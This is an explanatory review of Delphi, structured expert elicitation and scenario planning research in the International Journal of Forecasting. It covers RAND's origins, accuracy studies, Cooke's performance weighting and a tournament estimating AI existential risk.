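# Delphi, scenario planning and structured expert elicitation in the International Journal of Forecasting

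## Three ways of asking experts about the future

Delphi, structured expert elicitation and scenario planning draw on experts' knowledge about the future when data are too scarce for a statistical model. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions anonymously in rounds. After each round they see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed, documented procedure to obtain and combine experts' probabilities or ranges. Scenario planning produces several coherent accounts of how the future could unfold, which an organisation uses to test its plans rather than as predictions.

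Much of the research on these methods has appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, which dates from 1985, according to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Forecasting* (2020). Elsevier publishes the journal quarterly as the institute's official publication. The institute wants it to unify the field and close the gap between theory and practice. The institute's *Call for applications for editor in chief international journal of forecasting* (2026) lists the journal's subjects, which include economics, energy, finance, machine learning and climate science.

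### When the data run out

Bolger and Wright (2017) argue in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future* that forecasters need expert judgment unless the task is routine and short-term and the data are plentiful. A bakery with ten years of daily sales, for example, can forecast next week's demand from its own records, but few forecasting problems are this easy. The further ahead forecasters look, the less the future resembles the past. A company with a new kind of device has no sales history to extrapolate, even for next month. Judgment is also needed where a good model exists, because someone has to choose the model's inputs, decide how far it applies and interpret its output.

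Experts are prone to overconfidence, which is hard to correct. The ranges they give for unknown quantities tend to be too narrow. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated person gives a 70 per cent probability, about 70 per cent happen. Weather forecasters, bridge players and people who bet on horses are fairly well calibrated. Bolger and Wright attribute this to practice, since such people state odds routinely and soon learn whether they were right. An engineer who estimates the arrival date of a technology thirty years away has neither regular practice nor quick feedback.

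### What goes wrong in a meeting

An organisation that consults several experts usually gets several answers. It can choose one adviser or have the experts meet until they agree. In *Delphi* (1967), Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation described the problems with such meetings, drawing on two decades of psychological studies of committees. The person who talks most tends to sway the group, but skill at swaying it had no significant correlation with competence on the problem. Irrelevant and repeated remarks obscure the useful ones, and the group presses its members to compromise. Dalkey's colleague Olaf Helmer added, in *Analysis of the Future* (1967), that people dislike abandoning opinions they have voiced in public and tend to follow the majority.

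*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) reviews later studies, which found that members of a group talk mostly about what they all know already and often fail to mention what only one of them knows. This defeats the purpose of inviting different specialists. Suppose four economists and an electrical engineer discuss the future price of solar power. They may spend the hour on interest rates, which the economists all understand, while the engineer never mentions a coming change in manufacturing.

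One remedy is to skip the meeting and average the experts' separate estimates. Researchers call people whose estimates are combined this way, without any interaction, a statistical group, and people who discuss a question freely, as in an ordinary meeting, an interacting group. Averaging is surprisingly hard to beat. Dalkey (1969) pointed out in *The Delphi Method* that the median, the middle estimate when all are in order, is always at least as close to the truth as half the group's estimates are. If the truth lies below the median, the estimates at or above the median, which make up at least half the total, are all at least as far from the truth as the median is. The same argument works in reverse if the truth lies above the median.

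But averaging cancels only errors that point in different directions, not an error that everyone shares. Members of a statistical group also learn nothing from each other, so the engineer's fact influences only one of the five estimates. Some procedures therefore allow controlled contact. In the nominal group technique, members estimate alone, discuss the question face to face, then estimate alone again, whereas members of a Delphi panel do not meet face to face.

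### Delphi, round by round

The Delphi method came out of "Project Delphi", a RAND project of the early 1950s. Helmer and Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs a Soviet attack would need to cripple the United States. The panel was made up of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. According to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360. The work stayed secret for about a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) published an abridged account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

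Wider interest in Delphi followed a RAND study of future technology, Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). Dalkey guessed that by 1969 well over a hundred Delphi studies were finished, under way or planned. He thought the name somewhat misleading because the method had little in common with an oracle.

A modern Delphi often opens by asking experts to list, in their own words, the factors or events they think matter. The organisers, usually called facilitators, turn these into precise questions. RAND's own exercises typically skipped this step and asked for numbers from the start. Each expert answers the questions privately, usually on a written questionnaire. The facilitator then reports back the median and the interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers. In the RAND version, experts whose next answers fell outside that range had to justify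 them in writing. The facilitator summarised these justifications, called rationales, for everyone, invited counter-arguments and asked for fresh estimates. According to McKiernan's encyclopedia entry *Delphi Method*, three rounds are the usual limit before ideas dry up and people get bored. The median of the last round serves as the group's answer.

Each feature addresses one complaint about committees. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant talkers. Controlled feedback keeps out noise, because members receive only the facilitator's summary. The final median eases the pressure to conform, because every opinion counts in the result and a spread of views at the end is normal.

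Helmer illustrated the procedure with the question of when a machine would exist that could take standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ran as late as 2100. After four rounds the median had moved much earlier, to 1990, and the middle half of the answers lay between 1985 and 2000. Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had produced the shift. No such machine existed by 2000, so the experts had converged on dates that were too early.

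In an invented example, five experts estimate the chance that a city's new tram line will open by the end of next year, and each adds a short rationale. Their estimates are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 per cent, so the median is 30. The expert who said 90 explains that the operator has already begun to train drivers, which the others did not know. After reading this, the experts revise their estimates to 20, 35, 40, 45 and 80, in the same order, which raises the median to 40.

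The sceptics raised their estimates, and the optimist came down a little. The median rose from 30 because the expert at 20 moved to 35 and the expert at 30 moved to 40. If every expert had moved towards 30 without passing it, the range would have narrowed and the median would have stayed the same. A plain average of the first answers would have reflected the news about the drivers only through the estimate of the one expert who had it.

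None of this shows that the forecast improved. The estimate of 40 per cent was better than 30 only if the line opens on time. The panel may have given too much weight to the evidence about drivers, since operators sometimes train staff for lines that then open late. To learn whether feedback helps, a researcher needs many questions with known answers and a comparison group that received no feedback.

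In an early RAND experiment, 23 people answered twenty almanac-style questions using the Delphi method, while 11 others reconsidered their answers without any feedback. The second group converged about as much as the first on all but two questions, and its answers were as accurate. Thinking again may therefore account for a good part of what looks like learning from others, though we can't tell how much from one small experiment.

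Dalkey's larger set of experiments, in 1968, was more encouraging. Students answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. After feedback, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and did not change on 80. It improved partly because people who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate, while those who changed tended to move towards the group, which pulled the average in the right direction. But the answers converged faster than they improved, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too much. A narrow final range in a Delphi report is weak evidence that the experts are right. The participants in these experiments were students guessing at facts, not specialists forecasting events. Rowe and Wright reviewed the later trials in IJF in 1999.

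### Probability distributions and contrasting futures

Structured expert elicitation grew out of risk assessment, where analysts needed numbers for earthquakes, volcanoes, climate change and threats to the food supply. Bolger and Wright call it expert knowledge elicitation. The procedure covers how the organisers choose and train experts, word the questions and combine the answers. Experts must answer in numbers because even the same person uses phrases like "quite likely" to mean different things at different times. For an unknown quantity, an expert commonly gives three values: a low one that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. The analyst uses these values to build a probability distribution, which shows how likely each possible answer is.

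Protocols differ most in how they combine several experts' distributions. In the Sheffield method, experts first judge alone, then discuss their judgments in a facilitated workshop until they agree on one distribution. Other protocols combine the distributions with a formula. Equal weighting counts every expert's judgment equally, as Delphi studies usually do. Performance weighting gives more weight to experts who did better on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Roger Cooke's Classical Model is the best-known example. Researchers still disagree about whether performance weighting is worth the extra effort.

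In a typical scenario planning workshop, managers and outside experts pick an issue that worries the organisation, separate what is more or less fixed from what is both important and uncertain, and trace how causes could combine into different outcomes. They do not usually attach probabilities to these outcomes. Bolger and Wright state that scenario planning is "not a forecasting method", but they treat it as related to elicitation because both use experts from the framing of a problem through to the decision.

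The three methods produce very different results for the tram line. Delphi gives a group estimate, 40 per cent, with the remaining spread of opinion and the reasons for it. An elicitation might yield a distribution over the opening date, with a 5 per cent chance that the line opens before next March, an even chance that it opens before the following January, and a 5 per cent chance that it takes more than four years. Scenario planners would give the transport authority a set of contrasting futures. In one, the line opens early and commuters switch to it from their cars. In another, the money runs out and commuters have to rely on buses. The authority can then ask whether its plan for a new depot makes sense in both.

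Researchers can eventually score an estimate or a distribution against events, but they cannot score a scenario in the same way. The people who wrote the scenario may also work to bring about the future they liked or to prevent the one they feared. In practice, organisations mix the methods. McKiernan recommends feeding Delphi results into scenarios, and the IDEA protocol, which Anca Hanea and colleagues described in IJF, combines revision of estimates from Delphi, structured discussion from Sheffield and weighting from Cooke.

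### The methods in the journal

In their 2017 introduction to an IJF special issue, Bolger and Wright proposed that forecasters use the elicitation techniques of risk assessment to anticipate the future more generally, treating experts as a source of data whose quality the organisers must check. Research on judgmental forecasting had typically relied on experiments in which individuals, often students, made short- or medium-range forecasts. Elicitation and scenario studies covered groups of professionals and longer horizons, but they were usually single cases without a comparison group. The experimental findings may therefore not apply to real experts, and the case studies do not establish whether the method helped.

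The two authors acknowledged this weakness in their own camp. Cases do not obviously generalise, and forecasts for distant dates cannot be checked in time to be useful. They also cited evidence that simple forecasting methods tend to beat complex ones, which weakens the case for elaborate protocols. They asked for more experiments with true experts on realistic tasks.

IJF's latest special issue on judgment, which follows others in 2007, 2013 and 2017, contains 21 papers. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, describes their subjects, which include COVID-19, election polls, demand planning and the errors people make with exponential growth. One paper reports a tournament on threats to humanity's survival, in which specialists were more pessimistic than generalists, especially about the long-run risk from AI. Several continue the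 search for exceptional forecasters, which owes much to the discovery of superforecasters, people chosen for an outstanding record on short-range questions. The editors also list topics that had "slipped through the submission and refereeing process", including how scenarios and forecasting intersect and how interacting forecasters refine one another's forecasts.

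## Does Delphi improve forecasts?

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) counts the results of studies that compared Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than statistical groups, whose members never interact, in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than interacting groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Delphi had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. For example, two studies favoured the nominal group technique over Delphi, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference.

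### What a count of wins leaves out

If Delphi made no difference and each study were a coin toss, ignoring ties, it would win at least 12 of 14 studies less than 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its score against statistical groups. It would win at least 5 of 6 about 11% of the time, so its score against interacting groups is much weaker evidence.

Neither score measures how much Delphi helped. Each study counts equally, whether the win was narrow or large and whether it tested a few small groups or many. Delphi could win 12 studies to 2 and still improve forecasts too little to justify several rounds of questionnaires. Researchers may also have found it harder to publish experiments in which Delphi made no difference.

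Rowe and Wright were more troubled that the experiments often departed from Delphi as RAND had designed it. It was meant for specialists who each know part of a problem and can learn from the rest. The experimenters often recruited novices instead and asked them trivia, such as the diameters of planets or the tonnage of some material shipped from New York in a given year. They also often gave only an average as feedback. People who all know equally little about a subject have nothing useful to tell each other, and an average would convey little even if they did.

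The two reviewers therefore suspected that Delphi would do better when run as its inventors intended than it had in the laboratory. Some of the studies suggested this, since expert panels tended to gain more from the procedure than novices did. But it was still a conjecture, and Delphi's defenders could use it to dismiss any poor result by saying the study had not tested the method as intended.

The journal printed the review with commentaries by professors Ayton, Ferrell and Stewart, and a short preface by J. Scott Armstrong, *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* (1999). Armstrong noted that few studies had checked Delphi's accuracy, and that reports of those studies often omitted the relevant conditions. Readers could not easily work out which parts of the procedure mattered, or when it was worth using.

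### Delphi against meetings and markets

In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, most with four to six members. Eleven groups held an ordinary meeting, eleven used the nominal group technique, eleven completed a two-round Delphi and eleven traded in a prediction market. Traders used play money to buy and sell contracts that paid out according to the right answer, so the last price served as the group's estimate.

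Every group answered the same ten factual questions, all with percentages as answers. One question was what percentage of Americans were 65 or older in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1 per cent in 1900. The Delphi participants saw each other's estimates and comments between rounds, which is richer feedback than an average alone.

| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Questions significantly better than meetings | Questions significantly worse than meetings |
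|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

Delphi's average error was about a fifth smaller than the meetings', but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. The experiment had only eleven groups per method, so it could have missed a real difference of that size. Delphi and nominal groups had nearly the same average error, which fits the 1999 finding that Delphi has no clear advantage over other structured methods.

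The researchers also had the first, private estimates from the Delphi groups, the nominal groups and some of the market groups, so they could test whether interaction improved on a plain average of those estimates. Over the ten questions, all three methods were modestly more accurate than that average, but only Delphi's gain was statistically significant, on a one-sided test.

Before the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong had asked eight specialists to predict the result. Together the specialists ranked Delphi first, prediction markets second, nominal groups third and meetings last. They were right about Delphi but too hopeful about markets. Graefe and Armstrong suggested that the markets did poorly because traders could not explain their trades. When a price rises, other traders can tell that someone thinks the answer is higher, but not why.

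The experiment's design favoured meetings. None of the groups included a boss, and the members had much the same general knowledge, so there was little information known to only one member that a discussion could miss. Graefe and Armstrong expected structured methods to do relatively better where members know different things, but their experiment could not test this.

They also rechecked Delphi's 1999 score against meetings. Two of the papers had not measured accuracy on numerical questions, and without them the score fell from 5–1 to 3–1, still with 2 ties. If the two methods were equally good, Delphi would score 3–1 or better by chance almost a third of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats an ordinary meeting therefore comes from a handful of studies, although there is little evidence in favour of meetings either.

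Participants and researchers preferred different methods. Participants rated nominal groups most favourably on nearly everything, and meetings usually came second. Delphi groups reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their answers. People in meetings had the least confidence in theirs, although they thought they had cooperated well. A manager who chooses the method people enjoy most will probably choose one with face-to-face discussion, but Graefe and Armstrong knew of no evidence that satisfied groups are more accurate.

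### Why panellists change their minds

Rowe and Wright wanted researchers to study how individual judgments change between rounds instead of comparing final answers. A panel's median can improve only if enough panelists move in the right direction. Panelists who see only the median learn where the others stand but not how well informed they are, so they have little basis for choosing between following the majority and ignoring it. If they also see the reasons behind the others' estimates, they can assess those reasons before deciding whether to change their own.

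Two experiments in the review suggest that sharing reasons makes forecasts more accurate. In one, some people answered again without feedback, some saw the group's average, and some read other people's reasons without any averages. Those who read reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes improved accuracy, while changes in the other two conditions did not. In the other experiment, panels that received reasons along with the median and range were more accurate than panels that received only those statistics.

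A more recent experiment is less encouraging. Bolger and colleagues studied how the size of a panel and the variety of its arguments affect opinion change. They simulated the panels because, by their calculation, a proper comparison of five-person with nine-person panels would need 840 people. Thirty people first answered ten yes/no questions about coming events and wrote reasons for their answers. Another 252 people, recruited online, then made the same forecasts, and the researchers showed each of them 6, 9, 12, 15 or 18 of the collected answers with the reasons. Two-thirds of the answers shown to each participant were the opposite of the participant's own.

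One question was whether China and the United States would resume talks to ease their trade war. Two typical arguments, both sensible but inconclusive, were that the countries had to talk because both were losing money, and that pressure to keep jobs in America would prolong the stand-off.

Participants mostly kept their answers, switching just over one in ten even in the conditions with the most change. Switches from wrong to right were about as common as switches from right to wrong, so accuracy did not improve. On one question, the arguments mostly moved people to the wrong answer. Participants had room to improve, since on nine of the ten questions between 20 and 50 per cent of them had started with the wrong answer.

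People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking switched more often, but those who started out less confident did not. This is a problem for Delphi, which works best if the people who change their opinions are those with weak grounds for them. In Dalkey's experiments at RAND, people who kept their original answers tended to be more accurate.

Neither the size of the panel nor the variety of arguments affected accuracy. Size did affect how often people switched: they switched less in simulated groups of 10 than in groups of 7, but more in groups of 13 to 19. Bolger and colleagues speculated that participants weighed the arguments in small groups, became overloaded in medium-sized ones and followed the majority in large ones. Belton, Wright and colleagues used the same design in *Delphi with feedback of rationales* to measure how demanding people found the task, and their results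 give this idea little support. Participants rated the workload as moderate, about the same as people rate ordinary computer work, and groups of up to 19 showed no general sign of overload. The only hint of strain was in the largest groups, where people who read varied arguments found the task harder than people who read versions of the same ones.

This experiment does not show that rationales are useless. The participants and the people whose reasons they read were members of the public with no special knowledge. The rest of each participant's group was fictitious, so nobody could reply. The questions also allowed only yes or no answers, so a participant who grew less sure of a "no" counted as unmoved unless she switched to "yes". In a real Delphi, a panellist can make a smaller change, such as the move from 20 to 35 per cent in the tram example. Bolger and colleagues noted that opinions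 tend to shift much more in real Delphi surveys.

There is even less evidence on the effect of size in real panels. Bolger and colleagues found only two earlier studies that tested it directly. One compared groups of 3, 7 and 11 and found that accuracy fell slightly as groups grew while confidence rose, but it had at most seven observations per condition. The other ran only one group of each size. Handbooks recommend ranges from 5–20 members to 15–60, with little experimental support. Facilitators may do better to worry about which panellists drop out. Belton and colleagues cite research showing that panellists with dissenting views are more likely to leave, which can make opinions appear to converge even though nobody has changed their mind.

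### Discussion between two private estimates

If written reasons persuade so few people, panellists may need to question each other. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows this. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgments about biosecurity. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*.

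The experts first look into the question on their own and make a private estimate. For the probability of an event, each gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess. This order makes them consider evidence on both sides before they settle on a number. They then see how their estimates compare with everyone else's and discuss the differences, in person or online, while a facilitator presses them for evidence and alternative explanations. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these with a formula.

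The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and catch cases where people have read the question differently, not to produce agreement. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a ceasefire will hold at 80 per cent and another at 30. They may disagree about the war, or the first may count a ceasefire with occasional shelling as holding. Taking the median would hide this misunderstanding, which a short conversation would probably reveal. To allow this discussion, IDEA gives up some of Delphi's anonymity, which makes it very similar to the nominal group technique.

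IDEA's main test was a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. Five university teams forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan by a certain date. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) reported in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that IDEA performed well against an equally weighted average and a prediction market. Some results were not statistically significant, and the researchers warned that the study may have been too small to detect some important effects. They treated their findings as conjectures for others to test.

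A follow-up, *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, used data from all four years of the tournament, with 150 participants and 155 questions. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the square of the distance between a forecast and what happened. Their version runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.5 either way.

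Most participants who changed their estimates after discussion moved towards the actual outcome. Those who commented more, or who shared and read more sources, also had better scores. These results are more encouraging than those from the simulated panels, and differences in design may explain why. IDEA participants gave probabilities, which they could adjust by small amounts, and some were intelligence analysts or had specialist knowledge.

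But the tournament had no comparison group that estimated twice without discussion. Some of the improvement may have come just from people reconsidering their estimates, as in the early RAND experiment, where people who did only that did as well as the Delphi group. Active members may also have scored better because keen people forecast better, whether or not they talk.

Discussion can make averaging less effective, because errors don't cancel when members talk each other into the same mistake. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement* reports that the estimates in the tournament became modestly less independent, but that gains in group accuracy made up for this.

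### Japan's long record

The experiments and tournaments cover trivia or events at most about a year away. Organisations usually use Delphi to forecast much further ahead, and Japan is the best place to see how those forecasts turn out. Roughly every five years since 1970, it has surveyed experts about when particular technological advances will arrive over the following thirty years. More than 4,000 people took part in one recent round.

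In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba describe how the organisers of Japan's tenth survey showed experts the results and asked them again. The median date moved in only about a fifth of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed in about half. As in Dalkey's experiments, the answers converged more readily than the group's central estimate moved.

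According to *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*, experts in 2009 and 2010 judged that about 70 per cent of the topics from the first five surveys had been at least partly realised. They assessed whether each advance existed by then, not whether it had arrived when the panel said it would. A panel that forecast a technology for 1985 would therefore get full credit if the technology appeared in 2005.

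The same study shows how much depends on the partial successes. It gives the state of each survey's topics about twenty years after the survey:

| Survey | Year assessed | Realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

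If partly realised forecasts are excluded, the share realised after about twenty years never exceeds 28 per cent. "Partly realised" is also a generous category for a forecast of a date, since it might include a technology that works in a laboratory but that nobody can afford, or one that only a few hospitals use.

The questions in Japan's surveys got harder over time, so the fall in the share of fully realised topics with every survey does not mean that the experts got worse at forecasting. Advances that the panel expected in the near term made up 24 per cent of the topics in the first survey but under 2 per cent in the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often when a technology would come into wide use, which depends on prices, laws and habits as well as engineering. Assessors tended to mark such topics as partly realised.

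## Experts tested on known answers, and panels on AI timelines and risk

Japan's organisers had to wait decades to learn how well their panels had done. Cooke's Classical Model tests experts much sooner, usually with ten to fifteen calibration questions from their own field, and weights them by their results. Analysts have used the method for volcanic eruptions, food-borne diseases and the melting of ice sheets.

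### Scoring an expert

An expert gives a low, middle and high value for each question, and these values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert's probabilities are right, about 5 per cent of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45 per cent in each of the two middle intervals, and 5 per cent in the highest.

*Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to a paper in IJF, gives the formulas. Suppose there are $N$ questions. Let $s_i$ be the share of true answers that fell in interval $i$, and $p_i$ the expected share. The analyst calculates

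$$2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where an empty interval adds nothing. The sum, known as relative entropy, is zero if the observed shares match the expected ones and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large through bad luck. Analysts read it from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

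Two hypothetical volcanologists, Ana and Ben, each answer ten questions. Ana's four intervals contain 0, 5, 5 and 0 true answers. The formula gives 2.11, and her calibration score is about 0.55. Ben's intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six true answers fell outside his ranges, though he expected only one in ten to do so. The formula gives 15.01, and his score is about 0.002.

The chi-square distribution is only an approximation with so few questions, so small differences in score mean little, but the gap between Ana and Ben is far too large to dismiss for that reason. Ana could not have scored 1, because a perfect match would need half an answer in each outer interval. The best possible split across the four intervals (1, 4, 4 and 1) scores about 0.83.

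The score measures how good an expert's probabilities are, not how close the middle estimates are to the truth. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which an expert's middle estimate is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. That expert could get the pattern 1, 9, 0 and 0, because an exact hit counts as falling in the interval below the middle value. The pattern scores about 0.003, almost as bad as Ben's score.

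An expert could also get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful. The Classical Model therefore adds an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over the whole range of plausible answers. Halving the width of the ranges roughly doubles this score. The expert's weight is

$$\text{weight} = \text{calibration score} \times \text{information score}$$

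if the calibration score reaches a cut-off, and zero otherwise. If Ben's narrow ranges earn him an information score of 3 and Ana's earn her 1, their weights are 0.006 and 0.55, so Ana has 99 per cent of the say even without a cut-off. The analyst usually picks the cut-off at which the panel's combined distribution scores best on the calibration questions. This can leave one or two experts with all the weight.

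Most experts do poorly on this test. In the studies that Cooke and his colleagues have collected since 2006, only 140 of 530 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, the usual threshold in statistics.

### Whether the weights are worth the trouble

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compares ways of combining experts' estimates, using those 49 studies and their 580 calibration questions. The simplest is to average the experts' medians. The alternative is to average their whole distributions, weighting the experts equally or by performance, and take the median of the result.

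How experts' estimates are combined can matter a great deal. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533. The combined distributions had medians close to 200 under both kinds of weighting. A few very high guesses can pull up an average, but they have much less effect on the median of a combined distribution.

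Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges is worse still. If one expert is 90 per cent sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90 per cent sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. A combined distribution would still include both of the original ranges as possibilities.

Cooke and colleagues report that equally weighted distributions improved on the average of medians by 46 per cent, and performance-weighted distributions by 65 per cent. This means that the typical error of the average of medians was 1.46 times that of the equally weighted distributions and 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted ones, so the error fell by about 32 and 39 per cent. Most of the gain came from asking for distributions, which requires no calibration questions. Performance weighting reduced the remaining error by about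 12 per cent.

Even that may be too generous. Cooke and colleagues do not mention holding back any questions for this comparison, so they apparently used the same questions to set the weights and to score the result. The 46 per cent figure does not have this problem, because equal weights do not depend on the experts' scores.

The researchers also ran a fairer test, in which they set the weights using 80 per cent of a study's questions and scored the combined distributions on the rest, repeating this over many different splits. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, but the score was calibration multiplied by information, not distance from the truth. On calibration alone, equal weighting did slightly better, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weighting scored higher overall because it produced narrower distributions, and it helped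 most in panels with one exceptionally well-calibrated member.

Hemming and colleagues found much the same on a smaller scale. They applied the Classical Model to 58 experts, in eight groups, who had used the IDEA protocol to answer 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find. Performance weighting narrowed the groups' ranges but hardly changed their calibration. Under some versions of the weighting, a few groups' best estimates were less accurate than a mid-ranking individual's. The researchers concluded that performance weighting can help but is not guaranteed to. They too tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, and they had trouble finding questions about the reef that monitoring data would answer within three to six months.

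Cooke and colleagues reply to such doubts by arguing that experts do differ in skill. They randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to see how much experts would appear to differ through luck alone. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They also take this as evidence against equal weighting, which goes too far, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions are too few to identify the best of them.

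Despite their dispute, both camps found that averaging the ends of experts' ranges makes a panel overconfident, and that combining whole distributions is better. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that analysts should not combine point estimates at all. Experts make so many extreme errors that an average may never stabilize as the panel grows, and adding experts can make it worse. Larger and more varied panels do help when analysts combine distributions. Cooke's warning applies most clearly to averages of quantities such as costs or dates. The median, which Delphi studies use, is much less sensitive to extreme answers.

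### A tournament on human extinction

Performance weighting works only if skill on the calibration questions carries over to the questions that matter. That is plausible for a volcanologist who answers questions about past eruptions and then forecasts the next one. It is much less clear what would qualify someone to estimate the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online within their own group. Later stages brought superforecasters and specialists together, and teams wrote up the main arguments on each question.

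The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other specialists and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted this best earned more. FRI also gave prizes for persuasive rationales.

Hadshar, in an article written with FRI, gives median estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from AI. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

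| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

About 30 AI specialists and 88 superforecasters answered these questions. The specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. Yet when FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both gave the largest share to AI.

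Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially if no result will embarrass them for decades. Participants who were most worried about AI gave extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

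Some participants offered simpler explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They recalled hasty notes, replies that took more than a week, and teammates mostly identified only by anonymous usernames. One wished there had been calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Another commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the specialists had dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

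The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) then tried a more intensive format with 22 people, some very concerned about AI and others sceptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 and again barely changed their estimates. FRI looked for questions that would soon be resolved and might settle the disagreement, but participants expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

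In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger said that participants had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and largely understood each other's arguments. Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous.

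### Specialists or superforecasters

Superforecasters have proven records, which few specialists can claim. In the tournament, they gave mostly practical reasons for their low estimates, arguing that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places and humans would fight back. The specialists may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42 per cent of all the tournament's specialists had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Superforecasters were better at this than specialists, but only because they were better at predicting the answers of other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

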